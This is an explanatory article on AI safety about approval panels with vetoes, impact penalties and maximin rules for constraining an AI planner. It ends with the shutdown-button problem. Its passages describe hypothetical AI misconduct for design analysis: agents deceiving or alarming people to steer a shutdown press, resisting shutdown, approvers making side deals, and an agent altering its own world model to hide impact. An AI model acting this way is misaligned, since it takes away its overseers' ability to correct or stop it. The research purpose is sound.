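# Approval by agents with opposed objectives as a constraint on an AI planner

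## The parts of the scheme: planner, approvers, veto and null action

Approval by agents with opposed objectives is a proposed safety arrangement for AI systems that make plans. One system, the planner, searches for plans and proposes them but cannot carry them out alone. Several other agents, the approvers, judge each plan by their own conflicting goals. The plan goes ahead only if every approver accepts it. Any approver can veto it, in which case a harmless null action, usually doing nothing, takes its place. The hope is that a plan accepted by agents with conflicting goals will do little damage to anything any of them cares about.

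The scheme uses several approvers because nobody knows how to write down the right goal for an AI. Designers often describe an agent's goal with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Gaps in that function matter little in a weak system but can be dangerous in a powerful one. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of filtering spam from one e-mail account. A weak AI will sort the messages, but a powerful one could meet the same goal by shutting down the internet. The usual remedy is to add safety clauses (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone), but the list has to grow as the AI's influence over the world grows. An AI can also cause harm without malice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares this to clearing a rainforest, where the people who cut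 down the trees have nothing against the animals. A check by several approvers is meant to work even when none of them has the right utility function.

### One round at a reservoir

Suppose a planner runs a reservoir behind an ageing dam. One approver wants a high water level, the other wants a low one, and both want the dam intact. Their objectives are opposed, meaning that they rank at least some outcomes in opposite order. Suppose also that the water stands at 20 metres. As long as the dam holds, the high-water approver's utility is the level in metres, and the low-water approver's is 40 minus the level. If the dam fails, each approver's utility is −100.

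A round starts with a proposal, such as repairing the dam. Each approver works out the plan's expected utility, the average utility of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It does the same for the null action (or default), which is whatever happens if someone blocks the plan. Here the null action is to leave everything alone, with a 10 per cent chance that the dam fails, so each approver expects 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−100) = 8. The repair cuts the risk to 1 per cent and raises each approver's expected utility to 18.8, so both accept and work can start.

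If the planner had proposed draining the reservoir to 5 metres, where the dam cannot fail, the low-water approver would have expected 35 and accepted. The high-water approver would have refused, because it would have expected 5, less than the 8 it gets from the null action. A single refusal vetoes the proposal.

| Plan | Water level | Chance of dam failure | High-water approver expects | Low-water approver expects | Result |
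|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null action | 20 m | 10% | 8 | 8 | follows any veto |
| Repair | 20 m | 1% | 18.8 | 18.8 | passes |
| Drain | 5 m | 0% | 5 | 35 | blocked |
| Repair and lower the water | 15 m | 1% | 13.85 | 23.75 | passes |

A planner that added up the two scores would have drained the reservoir, because draining it scores 40 in total and the repair scores 37.6. Under a veto, a large gain for one approver cannot make up for another's loss.

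Approver *i* accepts a plan when E[*u*ᵢ | plan] ≥ E[*u*ᵢ | null action], and the approved set contains every plan that all approvers accept. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a feasibility study in which AI modules vote, uses the rule in its simplest form, where a proposal passes if and only if every module accepts it, without deliberation. The study treats this as a lower bound on how many proposals a group can approve.

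The approvers can still both accept a wide range of plans. The plan in the last row of the table passes because the high-water approver prefers a lower lake behind a sound dam to a fuller one behind a doubtful dam. With these numbers, both approvers would accept any repair that leaves the water between about 9.1 and 30.9 metres, and the planner chooses which one to propose. If the example had no dam, the two approvers would be exactly opposed, with one utility function the negative of the other (up to a constant, which affects no choice), and one of them would veto any plan that changed the expected water level.

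### What "do nothing" can mean

Everything above depends on the null action, and "do nothing" has at least three meanings.

The null action can mean no action ever. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with the AI to the world in which nobody managed to turn it on. They imagine that the switch-on signal runs through a wire in an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of interruption, so that the AI can estimate what the world would be like had the signal failed. Marklund and colleagues likewise draw the line between beneficial and detrimental performance at the value people would get if they deployed no agent. An AI that is on but idle differs slightly from one that is off, because its mere presence can influence the environment, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. This kind of null action can only serve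 as a basis for comparison, because nobody can go back and carry it out once the planner has acted.

The null action can also mean that the planner does nothing at this step, starting from the state its earlier actions have produced, and may propose again later. Or it can mean shutdown, after which the planner makes no more proposals unless someone restarts it.

Pausing or shutting down mid-task can cause harm. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a running chemical process in an industrial plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and an abrupt halt may release them, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. Sometimes even a clean halt is not enough. Under the guidance in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research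 Priorities* (2026), whoever controls an agent's environment must also reverse the agent's effects when necessary.

Suppose that the planner at the reservoir has removed an old gate halfway through the repair, and that stopping now leaves a 40 per cent chance of failure. The null action is then worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (−100) = −28 to each approver. The high-water approver now consents to draining, which is still worth 5 to it. A bad null action therefore makes refusal worse for the approvers and also leads them to accept plans they would otherwise have blocked.

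Comparing a plan with the wrong null action causes a different error. Suppose the repair has gone badly and the best way to finish it is now worth only 6 to each approver. An approver that compares this with the 8 it would have had without the planner will refuse, and will get −28. It should compare the plan with what will follow a refusal. One way to limit this error is to ask the approvers to judge the whole repair as a single plan that includes a safe stopping procedure. Finding such procedures is hard in general. Lindner and colleagues suggest a fallback policy that experts know to be safe, but warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

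### Three ways to build the check

Unanimity rules are old in politics. For example, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block a substantive resolution, and the status quo then stands. AI researchers came to similar rules through work on low-impact AI, which aims at systems that change little beyond their task, and through designs that treat one AI as a committee of subagents. Their proposals fall into three variants, which differ in who checks the plan and what happens when it fails a test.

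The variant closest to the reservoir story uses separate agents with vetoes. In *Creating a satisficer*, Armstrong (2015) has one agent design a machine and another decide whether to allow it. The designer wants some quantity *u* high and another quantity *v* low. The verifier wants *v* high and cares very slightly about *u*. The designer has no reason to propose a machine that raises *v* much, and the verifier will veto one that lowers it, which leaves machines that raise *u* and keep *v* about where it was. Since the designer doesn't know in advance what *v* is, Armstrong expects the restriction to work as a general limit on impact. In the comments on that post, jessicata proposed a simpler form. The designer knows *u* and pursues only *u*, and two other agents each have a veto. One wants *v* high, the other wants it low, and both have the same slight interest in *u*. The reservoir has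 much the same structure, with the water level as *v* and the dam as *u*. A later design, *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, puts two subagents with vetoes inside a single AI so that it will respond to a shutdown button.

A second variant has no approvers. A single agent holds a list of utility functions and acts only on plans that do at least as well as the null action on every one of them. It can choose among those plans by the maximin rule, which picks the plan whose lowest score across the list is highest. The system has no other agents to bargain with or deceive, but it also has none to provide a second opinion. The agent applies every test using its own beliefs, so one false belief can corrupt all the tests.

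The remaining variant replaces the hard limit with a price. Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI the utility function

*U* = *u* − *μR*,

where *u* is the task, *R* measures the AI's impact and *μ* sets how much impact counts. They offer several measures of *R*. One tracks a vast number of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalises the AI if its being switched on shifts their probabilities. Another looks at a large set of utility functions and asks how far the AI's being on changes the expected value of any of them. *R* is then the largest change, whether up or down.

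That last measure resembles a panel of approvers but behaves differently. If the world without the AI matches the first row of the table, the repair has an impact of 10.8 even though both parties gain, and draining has an impact of 27, all of it from the low-water side's improvement. A large enough reward can also outweigh any impact penalty. With *μ* at 1, a planner whose task function gives 50 for a drained lake bed would still gain 23 after the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore put an upper bound on *u* that the AI can easily get close to. They acknowledge that *μ* is hard to set. One can start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful, but the next step down may skip the safe range, and there may be no safe range.

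Lindner and colleagues write the penalty more generally, as the designer's reward minus *λ* times the distance from a baseline state. This form covers most later proposals, including those that researchers have tested in experiments. The choice of null action matters here too. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau, Ngo and colleagues, 2020) discusses an agent that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. If the penalty compares the result with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Comparing it with a world in which the agent does nothing at the current step removes that incentive, but it also removes the incentive to close a door that the agent opened on its way out, before the wind gets in and breaks something.

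### Four assumptions

No known study tests the whole scheme of planner, opposed approvers and null action. Most of the evidence is theoretical, and it bears on four assumptions the scheme relies on.

1. The approvers' objectives cover what people care about. If the planner seals the dam with a compound that poisons the fish, neither approver at the reservoir has any reason to object. jessicata raised this worry about Armstrong's design: where no *v* in the set comes close to human values, a plan could destroy those values without changing the expected value of any *v*. Armstrong replied that getting rid of humans would make almost any goal easier to reach, so a verifier that expects to act later would register the change. jessicata answered with a lottery. The planner hands the world to an agent with a randomly drawn goal and adjusts the odds until nearly every *v* has the same expected value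 as before; whichever goal wins, it is probably nothing like a human one. Armstrong and Levinstein's own suggestion is a set broad enough to contain roughly everything humans may care about, with a variety of other functions added as a precaution. Breadth has a cost, though. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* pointed out that with very many approvers, even a small chance of refusal from each makes a veto nearly certain. If a hundred approvers each refuse a plan with an independent probability of 5 per cent, it passes about six times in a thousand.

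2. The approvers' beliefs are sound. They accept or refuse on expectations, and expectations can be wrong. A high-water approver that believes the dam has an even chance of failing values the null action at −40 and will agree to drain the lake. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that an agent which measures impact with its own model of the world has an incentive to alter the model, so that a plan looks harmless without being so.

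3. The approvers do not collude. In a side deal, an approver trades its approval for something else, with another approver or with the planner. The high-water approver might accept a drained lake this year in return for a full one later. Not every bargain is a fault, since *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* relies on binding contracts between its subagents, but a bargain can also turn the veto from a safeguard into a thing to sell.

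4. The null action is tolerable. People have to be able to live with it, because it may follow any refusal. It must also not be the best outcome available for any approver, as *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* recognises: an approver that likes nothing better than an idle planner will veto everything.

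## Mathematical results: which plans unanimous approval lets through

Two standard theorems on linear inequalities describe the geometry of the reservoir example. Gordan's theorem gives the condition for some plan to make all the approvers better off, and Farkas' lemma gives the condition for their approval to protect people who have no vote.

Each plan has a list of numbers, *d*, with one entry for each feature of the world that might matter. Each entry is the expected change in that feature compared with the null action, so the null action is a list of zeros. Approver *i* has a matching list of weights, *u*ᵢ, with a positive weight if it wants more of a feature, a negative weight if it wants less, and zero if it doesn't care. The approver's expected gain, *u*ᵢ·*d*, is the sum of each change times its weight. The approver accepts the plan if *u*ᵢ·*d* ≥ 0.

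Three features are enough for the reservoir. Let *x* be the expected change in the water level in metres, counting a failed dam as no change. Let *y* be the gain in the dam's safety, scored at 1.2 for each percentage point cut from the risk of failure, because a failure takes either approver from 20 to −100. Let *z* be the change in the fish stock, which neither approver cares about. The high-water approver has weights *u*₁ = (1, 1, 0), and the low-water approver *u*₂ = (−1, 1, 0).

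The high-water approver accepts a plan if *x* + *y* ≥ 0, and the low-water approver accepts it if −*x* + *y* ≥ 0. A plan passes both tests exactly when *y* ≥ |*x*|, so the gain in safety must be at least as large as the change in water level in either direction. Repairing the dam is the plan (0, 10.8, 0), which passes. Repairing the dam and lowering the lake to 15 metres is (−4.95, 10.8, 0), which also passes. Draining the lake to 5 metres is (−15, 12, 0), which fails because 12 is less than 15. On a graph with *x* horizontal and *y* vertical, the approved plans fill a wedge that opens upwards from the null action.

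Suppose the panel gains an approver with weights (0, −1, 0). It wants a weaker dam, perhaps because it earns money building dams, and accepts only if *y* ≤ 0. Together with *y* ≥ |*x*|, that leaves *x* = 0 and *y* = 0, so the panel permits no change to the water or the dam. It still permits any change to the fish. A plan that killed all the fish would give each approver an expected gain of exactly zero, which is enough for it to accept. A panel can therefore block every change to the things its members care about and still permit any damage to everything else.

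### When every approver can gain

Gordan's theorem concerns plans that leave every approver strictly better off. It assumes that every direction of change is feasible, meaning that the planner can move any combination of features up or down, at least a little. Under that assumption, a plan that all approvers strictly prefer to the null action exists if and only if no weighted average of their weights is zero. (The shares in the average can't be negative and must add up to 1.)

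For the three approvers above, shares of a quarter, a quarter and a half give

¼(1, 1, 0) + ¼(−1, 1, 0) + ½(0, −1, 0) = (0, 0, 0),

so no plan benefits all three. For the high-water and low-water approvers alone, every weighted average has a 1 in the middle, so none is zero, and the repair does benefit both.

If some weighted average of the weights is zero, the same weighted average of the approvers' gains is zero for every plan, so the gains can't all be positive. Plotted as points, all the weighted averages of the weights form a line segment, a triangle or another convex shape. If none of them is zero, the shape doesn't contain the origin, and its point nearest the origin is a plan from which every approver gains. For the first two approvers, that point is (0, 1, 0), a repair that leaves the water alone.

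Two exactly opposed approvers always deadlock in this sense, because half of one's utility plus half of the other's is zero. The three approvers above also deadlock, even though no two of them are exactly opposed, so designers can't rule out a deadlock by checking approvers in pairs. A deadlock among some approvers doesn't stop the others from gaining. If two approvers disagree only about the water level and a third wants more fish, a plan to restock the lake will pass, since the opposed pair are indifferent to it.

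### Whom the approval protects

Suppose people's own weights are *w*. They would like every approved plan to leave them at least as well off as the null action. By Farkas' lemma, again assuming that every direction of change is feasible, this holds if and only if *w* is a non-negative combination of the approvers' weights:

*w* = *λ*₁*u*₁ + *λ*₂*u*₂ + …, with every *λ*ᵢ ≥ 0.

When *w* has this form, people's gain from a plan is the same combination of the approvers' gains. No approver loses from an approved plan, so people can't lose from it either.

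Residents who care only about the dam have weights (0, 1, 0), which is half of *u*₁ plus half of *u*₂, so the two approvers protect them. The approvers also protect anyone else who is indifferent to the fish and gives the water level no more weight than the dam. They don't protect a boating club with weights (3, 1, 0). Both approvers accept a plan that repairs the dam and lowers the lake to 15 metres, but the club's gain from it is 3 × (−4.95) + 10.8 = −4.05.

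The failure is worse when no approver gives a feature any weight. Suppose people care about the dam and the fish equally, so that *w* = (0, 1, 1). Every combination of the approvers' weights, (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), has zero in the last place. The plan (0, 1, −5) makes the dam slightly safer and harms the fish. Each approver expects a gain of 1 and accepts, while people lose 4. The plan (0, 100, −500) also passes, and people lose 400, so the damage is limited only by what the planner can physically do.

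When the approvers narrowly fail to cover *w*, smaller plans are less dangerous. If *w* is the sum of a part that the approvers cover and a remainder *e* that they don't, an approved plan can harm people by at most the Euclidean length of *e* times that of *d*. Designers therefore have a reason to combine a veto with a limit on impact, which keeps *d* short. The limit helps only if the measure of impact includes the neglected feature, and a measure that left out fish would have the same gap as the panel.

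Only half of each theorem depends on the assumption about feasible directions. Whatever the planner can do, no plan benefits everyone if some weighted average of the weights is zero, and people are safe from every approved plan if *w* is a non-negative combination of the approvers' weights. The other halves can fail when the planner's options are limited, because a mutually beneficial plan may not exist even though the geometry allows one, and a harmful plan may be unavailable. For example, if no available sealant harms fish, the missing weight does no damage at this reservoir.

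Economists know the same condition as Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, states it for a society choosing among risky alternatives. If the individuals and the society all maximise expected utility, and the society respects every unanimous preference, the society's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals'. Economists usually take this as an argument for adding up utilities. For a panel of approvers, it means that if enough plans are feasible, the panel will sometimes accept one that leaves other people worse off, unless those people's utility function is a weighted sum of the approvers'.

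### More protection, fewer plans

Adding approvers can only widen the range of people the panel protects and shrink the set of approved plans. The table shows what happens in the reservoir example as approvers are added one at a time.

| Approver added | Plans that now pass | People protected from every approved plan |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | *y* ≥ −*x* | those with exactly this approver's preferences |
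| (−1, 1, 0) | *y* ≥ \|*x*\| | those indifferent to fish who weight the water level, up or down, no more than the dam |
| (0, −1, 0) | *x* = 0, *y* = 0, any *z* | everyone indifferent to fish |
| (0, 0, 1) | *x* = 0, *y* = 0, *z* ≥ 0 | everyone who doesn't want fewer fish |
| (0, 0, −1) | only plans that change nothing | everyone |

In the last row, the guarantee is complete but the planner is useless. Danan finds the same relation in a more general setting, where requiring more criteria to agree leaves a society with more pairs of options unranked.

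Approvers differ greatly in how much protection they add relative to the plans they block. If the fish approver (0, 0, 1) joins right after the first two, the panel protects people with weights (0, 1, 1) and still allows the repair. This addition blocks only plans that harm fish. Adding (0, −1, 0) instead blocks every plan that improves the dam, without protecting the fish. Adding an approver with weights (0, 1, 0) does not change which plans pass, because its weights are already a combination of the first two approvers' weights. Even a hundred such approvers would protect only against mistakes by the others.

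### Taylor's maximin proposal

Jessica Taylor, the jessicata of the comments on Armstrong's post, has worked out the single-agent variant in detail. The AI has a set *V* of candidate utility functions, at least one of which the designers hope is right. It chooses the policy *π* (a rule for what to do in each situation) that maximises

the minimum, over all *v* in *V*, of E[*v* | *O*, *π*],

where *O* stands for observations programmed into the AI. Taylor shifts each utility function by a constant so that immediate shutdown has an expected utility of 0. Since the AI can always score 0 by shutting down, whatever it chooses must score at least 0 on the worst-off function. By the AI's own estimate, then, no function in *V* loses compared with shutdown. Engineers use a similar worst-case rule when they score an AI's output with several learned reward models and keep the lowest score.

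Unlike a veto, the maximin rule also selects a plan from the approved set. At the reservoir, a plan's lowest gain is *y* − |*x*|, so the AI repairs the dam and leaves the water at 20 metres. But the choice depends on the units of utility, because setting shutdown to 0 fixes each utility function's zero point but not its scale. Halving all the low-water approver's utilities doesn't change its preferences or vetoes, but it does halve that approver's gains, so the AI lowers the lake to about 16.4 metres.

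If *V* contains both some *v* and its negative −*v*, any change in the expected value of *v* pushes one of them below zero. The best possible minimum is then 0, which the AI can get by shutting down. Taylor accepts this as a safe failure because, although the AI may be unable to do anything else, it reduces no expected utility in the set. The fish example is a reason for some caution, since any other plan that leaves every function in *V* at exactly 0 ties with shutdown, however much it harms something outside *V*. The designers would therefore need to make the AI break ties by shutting down.

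The AI uses the observations *O* to learn which universe it is in. Suppose it considers two universes equally likely, and its plan would raise *v*₁ by 10 and lower *v*₂ by 6 in one, and lower *v*₁ by 6 and raise *v*₂ by 10 in the other. Each function gains 2 on average, so the plan passes. But one function loses 6 in either universe, so once the AI knows which one it is in, the minimum is −6 and it rejects the plan.

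For the same reason, Taylor wants the AI to have all the information that people have. If the dam's engineers know about a crack and the AI doesn't, a plan that the AI expects to cause no loss may have a large expected loss given what the engineers know. Nobody can write down everything people know, and Taylor worries that an AI that draws poor inferences from good information could be dangerous in the same way. The zero point is also hard to calculate, because the expected value of shutdown depends on things like how likely people are to build a beneficial AI later without this one's help.

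The AI might also use observations to find out which utility function is correct. Taylor's example has two candidate functions and three possible outcomes.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v*₁ | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| *v*₂ | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Without a signal, the maximin rule picks the compromise, outcome 3, which guarantees a value of 3. Suppose the AI will receive a signal before it acts, and the signal identifies the correct function 75 per cent of the time. Following the signal gives an expected value of 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.75 under whichever function is correct. This is more than 3, so the AI follows the signal. The choice doesn't depend on the prior probability of each function.

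This kind of learning conflicts with the earlier safeguard. The AI can learn this way only while the signal still gives information about which function is correct. The more information the designers put into *O*, the less the AI has left to learn from later observations, and if *O* already contains everything those observations could reveal, the AI learns nothing about its goal. Taylor saw no clear way to resolve the conflict without weakening the guarantee.

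**Adding a task and a shutdown button.** So far the AI has no particular job. Taylor adds one by having it maximise

*ε*E[*u* | *O*, *π*, *u*] + the minimum over *v* of E[*v* | *O*, *π*, *v*],

where *u* is the task, *ε* is a small number, and the extra *u* or *v* after the bar means that the AI judges each function on the assumption that it is the correct one. The guarantee is now slightly looser. If *u* runs from 0 to 1, no *v* can lose more than *ε* in expectation, because the AI would do better to shut down than to accept a larger loss. In return, the added term can get the AI out of a deadlock between *v* and −*v*, since it will accept a tiny change in *v* for the sake of progress on *u*.

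Taylor hoped that this design would also respond to a shutdown button. If people are less likely to press the button when *u* is the right task, a press is evidence against *u*, and the AI should then pursue *u* more cautiously. This works only if the AI treats the press as evidence and *O* has not already determined whether *u* is the right task.

Even then the AI may not shut down, because a low *ε* only limits the expected losses it may cause. Suppose it has slightly lowered some of the functions in *V* while pursuing *u*, and then learns from the button that *u* is wrong. Its best next move may be to repair the worst of those losses. Taylor calls this potentially quite dangerous, because people who press a shutdown button may not trust the AI's calculations enough to let it carry on.

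**A wrong function in the set.** A commenter asked what would happen if one function in *V* were a mistake. If the AI predicted that people would later notice the mistake and build another AI without it, it might try to stop them or build the mistake into the new AI. A reply pointed out that the zero point already includes whatever people would do after a shutdown, including building the new AI. Blocking the new AI would push the value of that AI's utility function below zero, which the maximin rule forbids as long as that function is in *V*. If it isn't, the objection still applies, and this is the same gap that came up with Farkas' lemma.

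The commenter also feared that the AI would devote all its effort to a function with much lower scores than the rest. Setting every function to 0 at shutdown removes differences in starting point, but the reply conceded that a function that is hard to raise above 0 can still absorb most of the effort. The commenter suggested combining the functions in a way that starts closer to an ordinary sum and approaches the maximin rule as the AI gains resources.

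### Incomplete preferences and the status quo

The lists of weights above treat utility as a simple sum over features, which suits the reservoir but not every case. The results also hold without that simplification. If *d* instead lists the change in each possible outcome's probability, an approver's weights are its utilities for those outcomes, and *u*ᵢ·*d* is still its expected gain.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, came to this form from a different question. The classical theory of expected utility assumes that an agent can rank any two lotteries, a lottery being a set of outcomes with probabilities attached. They dropped that assumption, which economists call completeness, and kept the other standard ones. They proved that such an agent's preferences match those of a unanimous panel. There is a set *U* of utility functions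 such that the agent ranks lottery *p* at least as high as lottery *q* exactly when

E*ₚ*[*u*] ≥ E*_q*[*u*] for every *u* in *U*.

If the functions disagree, the agent has no ranking. The theorem requires the outcomes to form a compact space, which every finite set does. Danan notes that in infinite-dimensional settings the standard assumptions are generally not enough to guarantee such a set.

Manolo (2002), an earlier manuscript of the paper under a pseudonym, shows that two panels produce the same rankings exactly when their functions generate the same non-negative combinations, up to adding constants and taking limits. This extends the condition in Farkas' lemma to a very large class of outcomes and to infinitely many approvers. Designers can therefore get the same rankings from quite different panels, because the members matter only through the combinations their functions generate.

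Manolo also shows that, under the theorem's conditions, there is always a single utility function that agrees with every ranking the panel makes, and that it can be built as a weighted sum of the panel's functions. But the panel can't be recovered from that single function, because it also ranks the options on which the panel is divided. At the reservoir, the summed utilities favour draining the lake, and the sum doesn't show that the high-water approver would object.

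A partial ranking doesn't settle what to do when the panel is divided, so the scheme defaults to the null action. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, analyses a similar rule for a single person who has one utility function but is unsure of the probabilities, and so holds a set of probability distributions. The person takes a new option only if it beats the status quo under every distribution in the set. Bewley calls this preference for the status quo inertia, and says that rationality doesn't require it. Choosing an option that is neither better nor worse than the status quo would be just as rational. Similarly, nothing in the approvers' preferences makes the null action the right response to a disagreement, so the planner's designers have to justify it on grounds of safety.

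Inertia does have one clear benefit. A person who switches freely between options he can't rank may end up back where he started, having paid a little at each step. Inertia prevents this because every switch must be an improvement by every standard. Approvers that compare each new plan with the current state get the same protection. However many plans they accept, none of them ends up worse off than it began, by its own expectations.

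The outcome depends on the order of the proposals. From the original reservoir, the approvers would accept a repair with the lake at either 20 metres or 15. Once either repair is in place, one approver vetoes a move to the other. By contrast, if the lake stood at 15 metres behind a repaired dam, an AI that used the maximin rule and still measured gains from the original null action would raise it back to 20, because that improves the lowest score. Under unanimous approval, the low-water approver would veto this change.

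In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth gives this dependence on history as the main reason for thinking in terms of committees. His example is an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza when it has pepperoni and mushroom pizza when it has mushroom. No single utility function describes this agent, but it can be described as a committee of two members, one who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushrooms, who must both agree to any swap. They would accept a pizza with both toppings in place of either, but would refuse to swap one topping for the other. His real-world example is financial markets, where the traders' wealth depends on the path the market has taken and they will never agree among themselves to redistribute it.

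Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles. The smallest such committee has as many members as the *order dimension* of the preferences. This is the smallest number of axes needed to place every option in a space so that one option is preferred to another exactly when it is at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. Each axis is one member's utility. If every topping is welcome, the four pizzas that two optional toppings allow need two axes, and the 1,024 pizzas that ten allow need ten. The order dimension is also the minimum number of approvers a designer needs to enforce a decision about which changes to permit. It can be infinite when there are infinitely many options.

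This construction covers options with certain outcomes. Wentworth left uncertainty as an open problem, and he was after a theory that handles uncertainty and dependence on history together. Dubra and colleagues' theorem covers lotteries when history plays no part. Both pictures also leave out trade between the members, which could lead a committee to accept swaps that it would otherwise refuse, and which came up again in a sequel, *Why Not Subagents?*

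### Agreement that rests on different beliefs

All the results about protection assume that the approvers have the same beliefs, so a plan is the same list *d* for each of them. If their beliefs differ, even exactly opposed approvers can agree to a plan that is bad for both.

Two approvers have utilities *x* and −*x*, and a gamble will set *x* to either +1 or −1. The null action leaves *x* at 0. The first approver gives +1 a probability of 0.9, and the second gives −1 a probability of 0.9. Each expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and accepts. If the gamble also lowers each approver's utility by 0.5, each expects 0.3 and still accepts. Their utilities from *x* always sum to zero, so together they are certain to lose 1. If they agreed on the probabilities, at least one would expect a loss and veto the gamble.

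Opposed objectives fail to block the gamble here because the approvers also hold opposed beliefs. We can treat the value of *x* if the first approver's prediction comes true as one feature, and its value otherwise as another. Multiplying each approver's utility by its probabilities gives the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.9). These don't point in opposite directions, so no weighted average of them is zero. By Gordan's theorem, there are plans that both approvers strictly prefer, including the gamble (1, −1).

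Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity, meaning agreement on a choice without agreement on the reasons for it. In his example, the people of a small, poor country all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some expect it to end their old way of life and welcome that. The rest cherish that way of life and expect the bridge to make it only a little more convenient. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside organisation no reason to fund the bridge, because their reasons contradict each other. It gives no reason against the bridge either. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives another example, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

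Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, infinitely many cases of spurious unanimity exist whenever two people hold different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite order. A panel of approvers has opposed rankings by design, so any difference in their probabilities is enough to create such cases. A planner that searches widely for plans that will pass may well find them.

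Whether this counts as a fault depends on what the approval is for. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies two parties with different beliefs who share one machine, and shows that a policy is Pareto optimal (no other policy is better for both by their own beliefs) only if it evaluates each party's interests using that party's own beliefs. The machine must also give more weight over time to whichever party better predicted the machine's observations. If the two approvers in the gamble started with equal weight and *x* came out at +1, the approver that had given +1 a probability of 0.9 would from then on count nine times as much as the other. In effect, the machine settles a bet between its owners, which may be what they want from a machine they share. But this makes their approval a poor safety check, because people outside the arrangement bear the risks of the bet,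 and the approvers' consent is no evidence that the plan is good for anyone else.

Mongin considers counting unanimity only when people agree on both the probabilities and the ranking of outcomes behind their choice. That would rule out the gamble, but also many plans the scheme is meant to allow. At the reservoir, for example, the approvers disagree about whether 15 metres is better than 20, yet both gain from a repair that lowers the lake to 15. Giving them a single shared forecast would rule out bets like the gamble and still allow plans like the repair, but it would bring back the weakness of the single-agent variant, where one false belief can spoil every test.

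Bewley's theory suggests a remedy that lets approvers keep their own beliefs. An approver could hold a range of probabilities and accept a plan only if it expects to gain under every probability in the range. Two such approvers would bet against each other only if one's lowest probability for an event were above the other's highest. If the first approver in the gamble put the chance of +1 anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, its worst case would be an expected gain of 0 against a loss of 0.5, so it would refuse. Wider ranges would also lead to more refusals of good plans, as larger panels do.

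Even approvers with the same objectives and the same initial beliefs can agree on a mistake if they have seen different evidence. Mongin's example is an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, put it back, and tell nobody what they saw. An observer then asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will say odd, because the other ball was probably black. If both say odd, the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

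The same thing could happen at the dam. Suppose a repair will fail only if two rare flaws are both present, and each approver has found one of them. Each thinks the other flaw unlikely and accepts, although together they have the evidence that the repair will fail. A rule under which approvers vote without deliberation, like the one in the feasibility study described earlier, would let the repair through. In the urn example, the two people only need to hear each other's answers, since each can then infer what the other drew and change their mind. Mongin conjectures that no fixed number of such exchanges would be enough in every case. Approvers that tell each other directly what they have found would avoid the problem, but they could also use the conversation to make side deals.

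## Analysis of one full design: two vetoing agents and a shutdown button

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, January 2024) presents the most fully argued design in which agents with opposed objectives each hold a veto. The AI contains two subagents, one that wants to work and one that wants to shut down, and it acts only when both agree. The design also gives them contradictory assumptions about a shutdown button. Contradictory beliefs can lead a panel to approve bad gambles, but here the subagents agree on a gamble that people want, in which the AI works until somebody presses the button and then stops.

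### The shutdown problem

The design responds to a problem from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines how to build a powerful AI that lets people correct it. An AI that maximises almost any utility function has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can usually achieve more by staying on. The paper studies a simple version of this problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button. The agent should do its job unless people press the button, and then it should shut down. It should neither prevent nor cause the press, and any successors or helper programs it builds should obey the button too.

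In the model, the agent acts, people either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which they did and acts again. The agent has one utility function for normal work and another for shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to use the shutdown function if people press the button and the work function if they don't. The agent's behavior then depends on how much utility a shutdown is worth.

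Suppose that a finished job is worth 10 and that people press the button 30 per cent of the time. The agent can falsely reassure people, which cuts the chance of a press to 5 per cent, or alarm them, which raises it to 90 per cent. Either action lowers the job's value by 1. The table shows the agent's expected utility.

| Value of a shutdown | Agent behaves honestly | Agent reassures people | Agent alarms people |
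|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.2 | 8.75 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.05 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 13 | 9.55 | 18.9 |

An agent that values shutdown too little deceives people to keep them from pressing the button, and one that values it too much frightens them into pressing it. Honesty is the agent's best option only when it values shutdown and continued operation about equally, and the two values must be closer when manipulation is easier.

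The value of the job also changes as the agent works, so a match set at the start won't last. Soares and colleagues therefore examined *utility indifference*, Armstrong's technique for restoring the match automatically. When people press the button, the agent receives a correction equal to the utility it would have expected without a press minus the utility it expects from shutting down. It then expects the same total either way, so it won't give up any utility to change the odds of a press.

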